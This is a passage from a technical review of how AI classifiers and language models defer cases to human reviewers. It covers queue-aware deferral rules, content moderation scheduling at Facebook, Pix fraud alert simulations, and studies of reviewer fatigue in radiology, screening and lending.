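- Whatever the accuracies are, regret grows no faster than √(*KT*), apart from logarithmic factors.

They also prove lower bounds that grow at essentially the same rates, so no other method can do much better in general. Delayed labels add little to the bounds, because at most eight deferred questions can be waiting at once.

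The bounds are a better guide to how regret grows than to how large it is. With the costs above, 21 confidence levels and 100,000 questions, the worst-case bound on regret is about 23,000, equivalent to that many wrong answers. The measured regret was between 100 and 452.

### Tests on mathematics and medical questions

The tests used 8,792 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 9,184 competition problems from NuminaMath and 187,005 medical exam questions from MedMCQA. Each run drew 100,000 questions at random, with repeats. The table shows the average regret over 100 runs for two language models, Qwen3-4B and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B:

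| Language model and questions | Pessimistic estimates | Less cautious version | Plain averages | Confidence taken as accuracy | Queue ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 | 71 |
| 4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 | 4,985 |
| 4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 | 5,248 |
| 0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 | 2,228 |
| 0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 | 21,540 |
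| 0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 | 21,832 |

The method in the last column uses the same kind of estimates as the less cautious version but ignores the penalty for waiting when it makes decisions, so comparing the two columns shows the effect of ignoring the queue. With the smaller model on MedMCQA, ignoring it made the regret almost 300 times as high. A full queue of eight adds a penalty of 0.24 every round, nearly as much as one wrong answer every four rounds. On GSM8K, where the larger model was right 95% of the time, few questions needed an expert and ignoring the queue did little harm.

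Another test varied the experts' speed, using the larger model and 50,000 medical questions. When the experts finished a question in 20% of rounds, regret was 36 for the less cautious version and 8,605 for the method that ignored the queue. When they finished one in half the rounds, the figures were 31 and 585. When they finished every question before the next arrived, both methods had a regret of 42.

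Taking confidence as accuracy worked well where the two were close. On two of the mathematics tests, it beat the more cautious version of the pessimistic method, the only version for which the paper proves its bounds. It failed on the medical questions, because agreement among the 20 attempts hardly indicated whether the answer was right. Even when all 20 agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. The less cautious version of the pessimistic method had the lowest regret in every row of the table.

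Plain averages failed because a lucky start can end deferrals for good, as described in the previous section. With a third language model on NuminaMath, regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across runs and was highest in the runs that deferred least.

Answers came faster but were less accurate when waiting carried a larger penalty. In a test with made-up accuracies and a penalty of 2 for each wrong answer, Saketos and colleagues raised the penalty for waiting from 0.005 to 0.5 per round. The average queue shrank from 2.8 questions to 0.2, and the share of deferred questions fell from 50% to 23%, but the share of correct answers fell from 91% to 81%.

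These tests used simulated experts instead of people. They were always right, because they gave the answers in the data sets, and they were equally fast on easy and hard questions. Questions arrived at a steady rate, so the tests included no surges.

The experts form a single pool, so the method decides whether to defer a question but not which expert receives it. A bank whose analysts differ would need a separate queue for each one. If each queue can hold up to eight cases, there are 729 possible combinations of backlogs for three analysts and about 387 million for nine, so the exact backward calculation soon becomes impractical.

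### When the model becomes less reliable

Wang and Rachev reach the same kind of rule for a model whose error rate at a given confidence level changes over time, for example because the mix of cases changes. Their system defers a case when the case's expected error cost exceeds the review fee plus the congestion cost.

During such a period, deferring a case prevents more errors. But more of the cases that follow are also likely to be deferred, which makes each place in the queue more valuable. Wang and Rachev prove that the system should defer more readily if the expected error cost rises by at least as much as the congestion cost. They assume this condition rather than derive it, and argue that it usually holds where errors are far more harmful than delays.

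They simulated a content moderation system with five reviewers:

| Policy | Average cost | Cases waiting or under review | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Threshold depends on the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Threshold depends on the queue and the model's reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The main reported result is that the last policy's cost was 55% lower than the fixed threshold's. This overstates the policy's advantage, because the fixed threshold left the five reviewers idle more than 95% of the time, with an average of 0.22 cases among them. A lower threshold would probably have done much better. Comparing the other two policies is more informative. Knowing when the model was unreliable cut the cost by only 3.5%, but nearly halved the rate of severe errors.

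### When faster drafts don't shorten the queue

Some organisations use AI to draft work that people then check. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that can either do each task by hand or review an AI draft. Producing the draft takes almost no human time, but reviewing it takes some, and an error the reviewers miss may come back later as extra work for the same team.

Their waiting-time formula allows any distribution of task times. If *S* is the team's total time on a task, the average wait is

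*W* = *λ* × (average of *S*²) / (2(1 − *ρ*)).

The square appears because a new task is more likely to arrive during a long task than a short one. Variation in task times therefore lengthens the queue even if the average stays the same. For the reviewer who finishes 10 cases an hour, the average wait at 90% utilisation would fall from 54 minutes to 27 if every review took exactly six minutes.

In their main example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts later need rework that averages about two hours and 20 minutes. The average human time per task is then 51 minutes, a saving of nine minutes, but the average of *S*² rises from 1.10 to 1.63. The formula gives these times in minutes:

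| Tasks per hour | Wait, by hand | Wait, AI drafts | Wait plus work, by hand | Wait plus work, AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 42 | 93 | 93 |
| 0.7 | 77 | 84 | 137 | 135 |
| 0.9 | 297 | 187 | 357 | 238 |

When fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, AI drafts make tasks wait longer because they make task times more variable, even though they save nine minutes per task on average. Above that rate, a team working by hand is close to overload, so the time saved shortens waits more than the added variation lengthens them.

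Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that AI can slow a whole workflow by making task times less predictable, but their example only weakly supports this. With AI drafts, the average task takes longer only at rates between roughly 0.48 and 0.67 tasks an hour, and then by at most about a minute, including the wait. The effect would be larger if rework were rarer but took longer.

The slowdown is clearer when checking and rework take more human time than the original task. If 25% of drafts needed rework instead of 15%, each task would take an average of 65 minutes of human time. Tasks would then wait longer at every arrival rate, and the team's capacity would fall from 1 task an hour to about 0.92, even if the AI produced its drafts instantly.

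For an overloaded team, AI drafts help only if they reduce human time per task and the team uses them often enough. If 1.1 tasks arrive per hour and each task with an AI draft still takes the original average of 51 minutes of human time, the team has to use drafts for at least 61% of tasks to keep the queue from growing without end. At 1.2 tasks per hour, even using them for every task is not enough. An organisation can misjudge whether drafts help if it doesn't count rework done by customers or another department.

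Congestion also changes how carefully reviewers should check. Spending longer on one draft makes others wait, so in the model a reviewer skips any draft whose chance of containing an error is below

cost of an hour of reviewer time / (*κ* × loss from a missed error),

where *κ* measures how quickly checking reduces the remaining risk. The cost of reviewer time includes the delay to other tasks, so it rises as the queue gets busier. In one example, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common but kept the number of tasks the same. The threshold for checking a draft rose from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so reviewers let through drafts that they would have checked before. This happens without any tiredness or carelessness, because the model's reviewers are minimising the combined cost of errors and delay. The results come from theory and simulated task times, with no data from a workplace.

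## Review queues in content moderation and payment fraud

Delays in review do more harm on social media, because a harmful post gains new viewers for as long as it stays up. In spring 2023 Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). That is four million posts per reviewer per month, so people can look at only a tiny fraction.

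### How Facebook sent posts to reviewers

Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe such a system in detail in *QUEST*. They built a simulator of Facebook's review queues while working at the company. A review job starts when a user reports a post or a classifier flags one. The job enters a queue with others that share attributes such as language, region and suspected violation. Reviewers' skills, such as the languages they know, determine which jobs they can take. When a reviewer becomes free, the system chooses a group of queues, then a queue within that group, then the highest-ranked job in the queue.

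One measure of a job's importance was its "review value", the harm that a review prevents for the effort it takes. It depends on the post's predicted views, its severity and the review time. Predicted views change while a post waits, so the system can reorder the queue. For fast-spreading posts, the researchers tested the score

predicted views × max(1, *w*₁*p*₁, *w*₂*p*₂, *w*₃*p*₃),

where the *p* values are the probabilities that the post is about civic matters, health or COVID-19, and the *w* values are weights. With a weight of 4, a post that is certainly about health and has 10,000 predicted views ranks level with a 40,000-view post on another subject. In the simulation, this weight achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of the three topics, with only a modest fall in overall coverage.

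Choosing between queues is harder, because if reviewers always take the most important queue they can work on, a less important one may never get attention. The alternative is to give each group of queues a percentage of the reviewers' time. Makhijani and colleagues compared the two approaches on 51 queues in three groups, A, B and C, with most of the valuable jobs in A and C. When reviewers were scarce, a strict order of A, B, C achieved more review value because nearly all their time went to A. With more reviewers, taking 60% of the work from A and C together and 40% from B achieved more, because the jobs in C no longer had to wait until B was empty.

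The company could also use the simulator to test a staffing change before making it. In one example, reviewers in Texas took over a queue from colleagues in India and the Philippines. Total reviewer hours stayed at 1,660, but utilisation rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to finish a job increased from about three minutes to 22 minutes.

This system used skills to decide which reviewers could take a job, without estimating which of them was most likely to get it right. Facebook estimated reviewers' error rates with a system called CLARA, but used the estimates to combine several reviewers' decisions on the same post. Makhijani and colleagues did not try sending posts to the reviewers with the best record on similar content. They left this for future work and expected it to conflict with fast turnaround.

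Lykouris and Weng summarise a 2022 account by researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, of a system that combines the outputs of several models into one estimate of severity. The system automatically removes clearly harmful posts and sends any other post to human reviewers if its severity could plausibly be above zero. One version chooses the next post for review by severity and predicted future views. Meta has also said that it trains its models on reviewers' decisions, so the choice of posts for review affects what the models can learn.

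### Errors that stay hidden because nobody reviews the posts

Lykouris and Weng built a mathematical model of this whole process. The platform makes three decisions:

1. Classification: when a post arrives, the platform keeps it or removes it.
2. Admission: the platform decides whether to add the post to the review queue.
3. Scheduling: when reviewers have time, the platform chooses which waiting post they look at next.

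The classifier's decision takes effect immediately, and a reviewer can reverse it later. A wrong decision does damage in every period until it is reversed, whether it leaves a harmful post up or keeps a harmless one down.

The model sorts posts into types by the features that the classifier can see. A post's cost per period is positive if the post is harmful and negative if people benefit from it. Let *r* be the expected loss per period if nobody reviews a post of a given type and the classifier makes the better of its two choices. Then *r* measures how much a review could save, and it can differ greatly between types with similar averages:

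| Type | Costs of individual posts | Average | Best choice without review | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Half +0.1, half −0.1 | 0 | Either | 0.05 |
| Y | 20% +3, 80% −1 | −0.2 | Keep | 0.60 |

A platform that sends human reviewers only the posts with an average closest to zero would choose type X, although reviewing a post of type Y saves twelve times as much as reviewing one of type X.

If the costs for each type are known, Lykouris and Weng's rule admits a post when

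*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*.

Here *ℓ* is the post's lifetime (the number of periods during which people view it), *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and *β* is a constant. With a lifetime of 400 periods, an *r* of 0.5 and a *β* of 1/20, the left side is 10, so the queue for that type can never hold more than 11 posts. A longer queue raises the threshold for sending a post to review, so the queue length works much like the counters of Wu and colleagues, except that it tracks an actual backlog. For scheduling, the rule multiplies each type's queue length by its review speed and takes the oldest post from the type with the highest result. It needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing.

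Lykouris and Weng measure regret against a benchmark that has limited reviewers but ignores waiting. In the benchmark, a review takes effect the moment a post arrives, and admissions only have to match review capacity over windows of up to *w* periods. A real queue cannot achieve this, so regret does not fall to zero even when the platform knows everything about its posts. With *K* types and a longest lifetime of *ℓ*, they prove that the rule's average regret per period grows no faster than

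*w*√(*Kℓ*) + *K*.

The square root comes from balancing two losses. A higher *β* admits more posts, which reduces the loss from posts that nobody reviews but increases the loss from a longer queue. The bound on the first loss is proportional to 1/*β* and the bound on the second to *βKℓ*, so setting *β* to 1/√(*Kℓ*) balances them. In some settings, any deterministic policy with fixed rules has a regret of at least √*ℓ*/6, so no such policy can improve on the square root in general.

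Simpler policies do much worse for long-lived posts. Suppose one post arrives each period and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. Leaving every post to the classifier has a regret of at least *rℓ*/2. Sending every post to reviewers has a regret of at least *rℓ*/6, because the queue keeps growing and most posts reach the end of their lifetime before anyone reviews them. If lifetimes quadruple, these minimum regrets quadruple too, while the bound for the new rule roughly doubles.

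A simulation tested the rule over 500,000 periods with two types of post. Staffing alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for 1,000. The rule's regret stayed close to zero for all lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods, while five policies that ignored the queue did much worse. One of them was given the arrival rates and staffing levels and adjusted its admissions to both. But it allocated all of the reviewers' time, so chance fluctuations could build up a backlog, and the policy could not adjust to it.

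All this assumes the platform knows the costs for each type. In practice, like the question-answering system in the previous section, it learns them only from the cases that people review. A common remedy is optimism, which here means using the highest plausible value of *r*, so that a type with few reviews looks worth reviewing.

Lykouris and Weng show that a system can fail to learn even when it uses optimistic estimates of the value of review. In their example, half of all text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but people view the text posts for much longer. Reviewing a text post therefore does more good than reviewing a video, even under the most optimistic estimate for videos. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers never get to a video. Without labels, the system's estimate of the average harm from a video stays at zero, so it keeps every video up.

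The optimistic rule scores a review only by its effect on the post being reviewed. It leaves out the value of the label, which could correct the classifier's decision on every later video. A platform that reviews only posts near the classifier's cut-off has a similar problem, because it never checks the types of post that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Facebook's system had a partial safeguard, because user reports could bring in posts that no classifier had flagged.

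The remedy is a second queue that holds at most one post. A new post enters it if the queue is empty and the evidence doesn't yet show whether posts of its type are harmful or beneficial on average. Reviewers always take this post first. Each label narrows the range of plausible averages, and once the range is clearly on one side of zero, posts of that type stop entering the queue. Learning adds terms to the regret bound. Over *T* periods, the largest of these is proportional to *Kℓ*/√*T* when *T* is large, so the regret per period from learning shrinks as *T* grows.

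In a simulation of 100,000 periods, text posts had a lifetime of 10,000 periods and videos 1,000. The optimistic method never reviewed a video, and each video it left up added 900 to the expected loss compared with removing it. The method with the second queue soon learned that videos were mostly harmful. By its formula, reviewing about 100 of the roughly 38,000 videos that arrive is enough to learn this. The second queue's advantage disappeared when videos lasted almost as long as text posts, because the optimistic method then reviewed them too.

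For a platform with very many types, another version shares what it learns across types with similar features and groups posts by review speed. Its regret bound does not depend on the number of types.

The simulations use two invented types of post, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often it happens on a real platform. The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and work as a single pool. Lykouris and Weng list reviewers with different skills as an open problem.

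### Which post to review first

When posts differ in harm and review time, the classic rule ranks them by the harm they do per minute of waiting, divided by the minutes they take to review. Suppose a text post gets 60 harmful views a minute and takes two minutes to review, while a video gets 100 a minute and takes five. Reviewing the text first delays the video by two minutes, which adds 200 harmful views. Reviewing the video first delays the text by five minutes, which adds 300. The text should therefore go first, even though the video does more harm per minute. The rule gives the same order, since 60/2 is 30 and 100/5 is 20.

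If a delay becomes more harmful the longer it lasts, the rule uses the current rate at which the harm is increasing, so a low-priority post moves up as it waits.

Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, study what happens when a classifier predicts each post's type and is sometimes wrong. The obvious approach is to treat every prediction as true, but each predicted type is really a mixture. Imagine 1,000 posts, of which 100 are threats and 900 are spam. All of them take equally long to review, and delay costs ten times as much for a threat as for spam. The classifier recognises 80% of the threats and mistakes 20% of the spam for threats:

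| Predicted type | Real threats | Real spam | Average cost of delay (spam = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 80 | 180 | 3.8 |
| Spam | 20 | 720 | 1.2 |

A post that the classifier labels as a threat is therefore only about three times as urgent as one it labels as spam. If urgency grows in proportion to waiting time and the oldest predicted threat has waited ten minutes, reviewers should turn to the predicted spam once it has waited about 30 minutes, but under the obvious approach they would do so only after 100 minutes.

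Lee and colleagues' corrected rule calculates these averages from the classifier's error rates. They prove that the rule comes close to the lowest possible cost of delay as a queue nears full utilisation. In a simulated queue with ten types of case, it also did better than the best of 672 versions of a deep reinforcement learning system that learned a schedule by trial and error.

The cost of delay depends on which types the classifier confuses, so two equally accurate classifiers can lead to very different delays. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the classifier that produces the lowest cost of delay. They warn that error rates can change quickly, for example when news breaks or people deliberately flood a platform. Estimates of these rates may also be biased if they come mainly from posts that people have reviewed, the labelling problem that Lykouris and Weng describe.

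A post's future views are uncertain too. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three rules that platforms use to rank posts. The first uses the probability that a post breaks the platform's policies. The second multiplies this probability by the post's recent views, and the third by its predicted remaining views. Two of the paper's four authors work at Meta.

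In one example, the rule based on recent views and the rule based on remaining views both go wrong. Each period, a text post and a video arrive, and reviewers have time for only one post. If it isn't reviewed, the text post causes 2 units of harm per period for five periods. The video causes 3 units in its first period, then has an even chance of causing no more or of going viral and causing 6 in each of the next four periods. A new video has both the higher immediate harm and the higher expected total, 15 compared with 10, so both rules review every video as soon as it arrives and never reach the text posts. The unreviewed text posts cause 10 units of harm per period.

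Reviewers do better to let each video wait one period, then review it if it goes viral and review the new text post if it doesn't. The waiting videos cause 3 units of harm per period, and the half of the text posts that go unreviewed cause another 5. The total is 8 instead of 10 because reviewers no longer spend time on videos that would have stopped doing harm anyway.

To find such schedules, Gocmen and colleagues calculate a price for a review slot, which is 10 in this example. They rank posts by their cost in the current period plus their expected future cost, which they cap at the price of a slot because the platform can still review a post later, once it knows more.

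| Post | Cost this period | Expected total from now on | Rank with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| New video | 3 | 15 | 8 |
| Video that has just gone viral | 6 | 24 | 16 |

For everyday use, they propose a simpler version that trains a model to predict remaining views up to a chosen cap. They tested it on the real viewing histories of YouTube videos, with made-up probabilities that each video broke the rules. Over a wide range of review capacities, it reduced harmful views by at least 3.6% compared with existing practice. It also needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours to prevent the same number of harmful views. The paper presents these savings as potential gains for a platform and reports no results from live use.

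### Assigning posts to reviewers at random

These rules determine when a post is reviewed. According to Lee and colleagues, platforms typically assign posts to reviewers at random, so that everyone has a similar workload and similar mental strain. Each reviewer then has a separate queue, and the ranking rule sets the order within it.

Random assignment does not account for differences in skill, so it loses the gains from matching described in earlier sections. It can also leave one reviewer idle while another has a backlog. If each reviewer can finish 10 cases an hour and is busy 90% of the time, a case waits 54 minutes on average when reviewers have separate queues. The average wait falls to about 26 minutes if two reviewers share a queue and each takes the next case when free, and to about four minutes if ten reviewers do.

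A platform can spread the work without these delays by using shared queues, as Facebook's system did in 2021. If reviewers work at a similar pace, a shared queue also gives them similar numbers of posts, but not necessarily similar numbers of disturbing ones. A platform could set a separate limit on disturbing posts per reviewer, as a bank limits cases per analyst.

### Fraud alerts that expire

Payment fraud adds a deadline for review. Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank, handles almost six billion transfers a month, and a bank can't reverse one after it goes through. A victim can ask for the money back, but in 2025 the official recovery process returned only 9% of the value of accepted claims. In one case the central bank documented, the stolen money left the accounts that received it within two to four minutes.

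A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes during the day and 60 minutes at night. In the simulator *PixSim*, the money goes out if nobody has decided by then. Every minute of delay does some harm in content moderation, but a held transfer costs the victim nothing until the hold ends, when the victim may lose the full amount. The classic ranking rule works poorly for such alerts because a bank gains little by starting a review that it can't finish in time.

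The simulator's standard team has six analysts, who would be busy 80% of the time with the expected stream of alerts. They take alerts in order of arrival, and half of all reviews take less than six minutes. Their chance of stopping a fraudulent transfer depends on the kind of fraud:

| Kind of fraud | Chance that the analyst stops it |
|---|---|
| A thief takes over the account | 85% |
| A criminal replaces a shop's payment code | 60% |
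| A criminal persuades the victim to pay | 55% |
| A criminal asks for a "mistaken" payment back | 50% |

The analysts also wrongly refuse 3% of the honest transfers they review. All six have the same abilities, so the experiments are about team size and the number of alerts, with no choice of analyst for each alert.

The fixed and queue-aware policies are the most informative of those tested. The fixed policy sends transfers above one risk score to analysts and automatically blocks those above a higher score. The queue-aware policy never blocks automatically and raises the score needed for an alert as the queue grows. The table shows averages from ten simulated runs for each team size. With no intervention, victims lost 78% of the money at stake.

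| Analysts | Money lost, fixed policy | Money lost, queue-aware policy | Alerts that expired, fixed policy | Alerts that expired, queue-aware policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13% | 22% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 18% | 22% | 19% | 1% |
| 4 | 29% | 24% | 59% | 3% |
| 3 | 34% | 32% | 77% | 12% |

With a full team, the fixed policy lost less than the queue-aware policy because it blocked the riskiest transfers without using any analyst time. As the team shrank, the fixed policy kept sending alerts that nobody could review in time. Over 20 runs, halving the team shifted the comparison by 10.6 percentage points in favour of the queue-aware policy, with a shift in the same direction in every run. Counting the harm to honest customers whose transfers the system refused hardly changed this result.

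The queue-aware policy's apparent win with four analysts is less certain. The researchers set a threshold for confirming it and then repeated the test on ten new runs, but the difference was too small to meet that threshold. They conclude only that the fixed policy loses its advantage at some point as capacity falls. The comparison also mixes the effects of two features, automatic blocking and attention to the queue. A bank could use both, and the results suggest that such a policy would be worth testing.

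More alerts expired than the shortage of analysts alone would explain. The simulator's designers set the number of alerts to keep about five analysts busy, so four should have had time for around 80% of them, but more than half expired under the fixed policy. This may be because analysts took the oldest alert first. In an overloaded queue, they would then spend much of their time on transfers whose holds were about to end.

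The timing of shifts mattered as much as the size of the team. When the same number of analyst hours was spread evenly over the day, 52% of the fixed policy's alerts expired. Scheduling more analysts for the busy hours cut this to 2%.

The loss figures probably overstate how well the policies would work at a single bank. In the simulation, every bank in the country uses the same policy, so the system can also stop stolen money when the first recipient tries to pass it on. If we count only money stopped before it left the victim's account, the queue-aware policy did clearly better with three analysts, stopping 40% compared with 24%. With six analysts, the fixed policy did slightly better, stopping 57% compared with 52%.

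The researchers assumed the review times and the analysts' accuracy because they found no public figures for either, and they warn that all the capacity results depend on these assumptions. If real reviews took twice as long, a team of six would have roughly the capacity of the simulated team of three.

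## When accuracy falls as workload rises

The simulated analysts in *PixSim* were as accurate at the end of a shift as at the start. A fixed limit also assumes constant accuracy. It treats an analyst with 20 slots a day as equally good on the first case and the twentieth, and unavailable for the twenty-first. If people instead get worse gradually, each referral makes the analyst less accurate on later cases, even when the analyst has free slots and no queue.

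### What one more review costs

Take the four cases from the earlier example again. On cases 1 to 4, a fresh Analyst A has a 0.95, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.80 chance of being right. B has 0.90, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.65, and the classifier has 0.60, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.78. This time neither analyst has a limit, but each review lowers that analyst's chance of being right on every later case by a fixed amount:

| Loss per earlier review | A takes | B takes | Classifier takes | Best total |
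|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | none | 3.49 |
| 0.01 | 1, 2, 3 | none | 4 | 3.44 |
| 0.05 | 1, 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.38 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 1 | 3, 4 | 3.33 |

These plans are the same as those produced earlier by limiting A to four, three, two and one cases, so fatigue alone can be enough reason to spread the work. In the last row, a fresh A is more accurate than B on case 1 by 0.05. But reviewing case 1 would lower A's chance of being right on case 2 from 0.90 to 0.78, so B should take case 1.

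If each review lowers an analyst's accuracy on every later case by *δ*, an analyst who reviews *n* cases loses *δn*(*n* − 1)/2 correct decisions on average. Adding one more case increases this loss by *δn*, wherever it falls in the day. If it comes first, accuracy drops by *δ* on each of the *n* cases that follow, and if it comes last, the analyst is *δn* less accurate on it. The loss therefore depends on the number of cases and not on their order. Order does matter if fatigue reduces accuracy more on hard cases, which should then come early, while the analyst is fresh.

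A bank can still plan such a batch as a minimum-cost flow. It puts no penalty on an analyst's first slot, a penalty of *δ* on the second, 2*δ* on the third and so on, and the solver fills the slots with the lowest penalties first. This stops working if analysts need a few cases to warm up, because the second slot then has a lower penalty than the first and the solver could use the second without the first.

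### A deferral system that counts reviews

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, build fatigue into a system with one classifier and one human expert. Their simulated expert has an accuracy that depends only on *ρ*, the number of cases the expert has reviewed in the current session. It first rises from *w*₀ to a peak:

*w*₀ + (*w*_peak − *w*₀) × (*ρ*/*ρ*_peak)².

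After *ρ*_peak reviews, it falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor, *w*_base:

*w*_base + (*w*_peak − *w*_base) / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*ρ* − *ρ*_mid))).

Here *ρ*_mid is the workload at which accuracy is halfway between its peak and its floor, and *k* sets how steep the fall is. Suppose an expert starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% after 10 reviews, has a floor of 70%, and is halfway down after 75 reviews, with *k* at 0.1. Accuracy is 98% after 50 reviews, 85% after 75, and 72% after 100. The two formulas don't always meet at the peak, and with some settings in the range that Zhang and colleagues allow, accuracy drops there by more than ten percentage points from one case to the next.

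Each decision now affects later ones, so the system has to plan ahead. Its state consists of the current image and the count *ρ*, which goes up by one when the human decides and stays the same when the classifier does. A neural network learns a policy by trial and error:

1. The training program draws a sequence of images and a random fatigue curve.
2. For each image, the network chooses the classifier or the human, and the system records whether the decision was correct.
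3. Two other parts of the network predict how many correct decisions and how many referrals will follow. The program makes small changes to the policy that favour choices with better results than predicted, after a charge for referrals.
4. If the human's average share of cases is above an upper limit, the charge rises. If it is below a lower limit, a bonus for referrals rises.

With limits of 55% and 65%, for example, the human takes about 60% of cases on average, but there is no maximum for any one session.

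Zhang and colleagues tested the system on the Chaoyang and mouse-bone images from earlier experiments, on everyday photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100), and on photographs sorted by emotion (Flickr10K). A session had 200 images for CIFAR-100 and 100 for the others. The four competing deferral methods assumed that the expert's accuracy was constant. The scores are average accuracy over all levels of coverage, in per cent:

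| Images | Best competitor | Fatigue-aware system |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Chaoyang | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Flickr10K | 63.3 | 64.4 |
| Mouse bone | 84.6 | 86.1 |

Further tests on CIFAR-100 varied how fast the expert tired. In one version, every system trained on the fatigue pattern it would face. In the other, the systems had trained on a wide range of patterns. The table gives the fatigue-aware system's lead over the best competitor, in percentage points:

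| Expert | Trained on this pattern | Trained on a range of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Tires normally | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Tires rapidly | 5.0 | 4.2 |

It is less clear that the system gains by sending cases to the human at better moments. The simulated expert's errors depend on how many images the expert has reviewed and not on the image, so an expert who reviews 100 images in a session gets the same expected number right whichever 100 they are. The best policy for a given number of referrals is therefore to defer the images on which the classifier is weakest, and knowing how tired the expert is helps only in deciding how many to defer. Because the comparison holds the average number of referrals equal, the gains must come largely from a better choice of images or from keeping the number of referrals more even between sessions. The comparison did not include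 the simple rule of deferring a fixed number of images with the lowest classifier confidence, which would have helped to separate these two explanations.

The model also leaves out recovery within a session. The count returns to zero overnight but doesn't change while the classifier is deciding, so the system can't learn when to give someone a break. The model also assumes that every image is equally tiring, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They did run one test with a decline from a real study, in which mammogram readers' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Their system again did best, though the decisions were still simulated. For a team, the system would also need a separate count for each member.

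### How much working reviewers decline

Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, found that error rates rose with workload at one US hospital. Its 16 neuroradiologists read more than 250,000 scans over seven years, and reviews of their work found 643 errors. The error rate was 1.34 per 1,000 scans in shifts of up to 19 scans, 1.88 in shifts of 20 to 28, and 2.60 in busier shifts.

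The odds of an error almost doubled between the lightest and busiest of these groups, but that is only about one more recorded error per 800 scans. The researchers chose the cut-offs that separated the groups most sharply, which tends to exaggerate the contrast, and they could not account for the difficulty of the scans. In shifts of 67 to 90 scans, the error rate was 3.03 per 1,000, or 2.26 times the rate in the lightest shifts. The researchers describe this as 226% higher, but it is 126% higher.

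A much larger study, *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, covered 2.9 million scans that radiologists read remotely, with 4,294 major errors. Shifts with an error had an average of 119 scans, compared with 68 for all shifts. A gap this large would appear even if accuracy never changed, because a shift with more scans has more chances of an error. If accuracy were equal on every scan, the expected average for shifts with an error would be the mean plus the variance divided by the mean, or 67.6 + 60.24²/67.6, which is about 121. The volume figures are therefore no evidence that accuracy fell. Errors peaked between 10 and 12 hours into a shift, which is more suggestive of fatigue. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a smaller study in which ten trainees on long shifts made major errors at a rate of 2% in the last two hours and 1% earlier.

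The strongest study that found no decline is *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024). It followed 360 experts who read mammograms from about 1.07 million women in England, with two experts reading each woman's images. The share of cancers the experts detected did not change significantly as they read 200 women's mammograms in a row without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, and their reading time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

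Part of the data came from a trial in which the two experts read the same women's images in opposite orders. Both called back fewer women as they went on, so differences between the women can't explain the change. The result for cancer detection is less certain than the flat line suggests. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five more women. If that effect is constant, the odds fall by 8% over 200 women, with a 95% confidence interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

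The experts also chose when to take a break. The study supports letting reviewers set their own pace, but a bank can't learn from it what would happen if a system kept sending cases to someone who wanted to stop.

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-month experiment with baggage screeners at an airport. Twenty-two screeners could work for up to an hour at a time, while another 19 kept to the usual 20 minutes. The airport measured detection by projecting images of weapons and other threats onto X-rays of real bags. The two groups detected almost the same share of these images, 85.5% and 85.7%. Within the long sessions, detection stayed level at a low or average pace but fell when screeners had to inspect many bags per minute.

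Buser and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which screeners who inspected more than 5.4 bags a minute detected 94% of threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. A count of completed reviews would not show this effect of pace. In the four-month experiment, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time, pace and the other measured conditions together. In a team whose members differ as much, matching cases to people would probably matter more than tracking fatigue.

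*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) examines the setting closest to a fraud team, a bank handling companies' requests to change the terms of their loans. In one month, an algorithm decided 64,950 straightforward requests, and most of the rest went to 30 credit officers, whose 26,501 decisions the study analysed. The officers approved 40% overall. For a typical request, the estimated approval rate was 36% before 11 a.m. and about four percentage points lower between noon and 2 p.m. It recovered in the afternoon and fell again after 5 p.m. The bank's software assigned requests in an order that officers could not change, so they could not have saved the easy ones for the morning.

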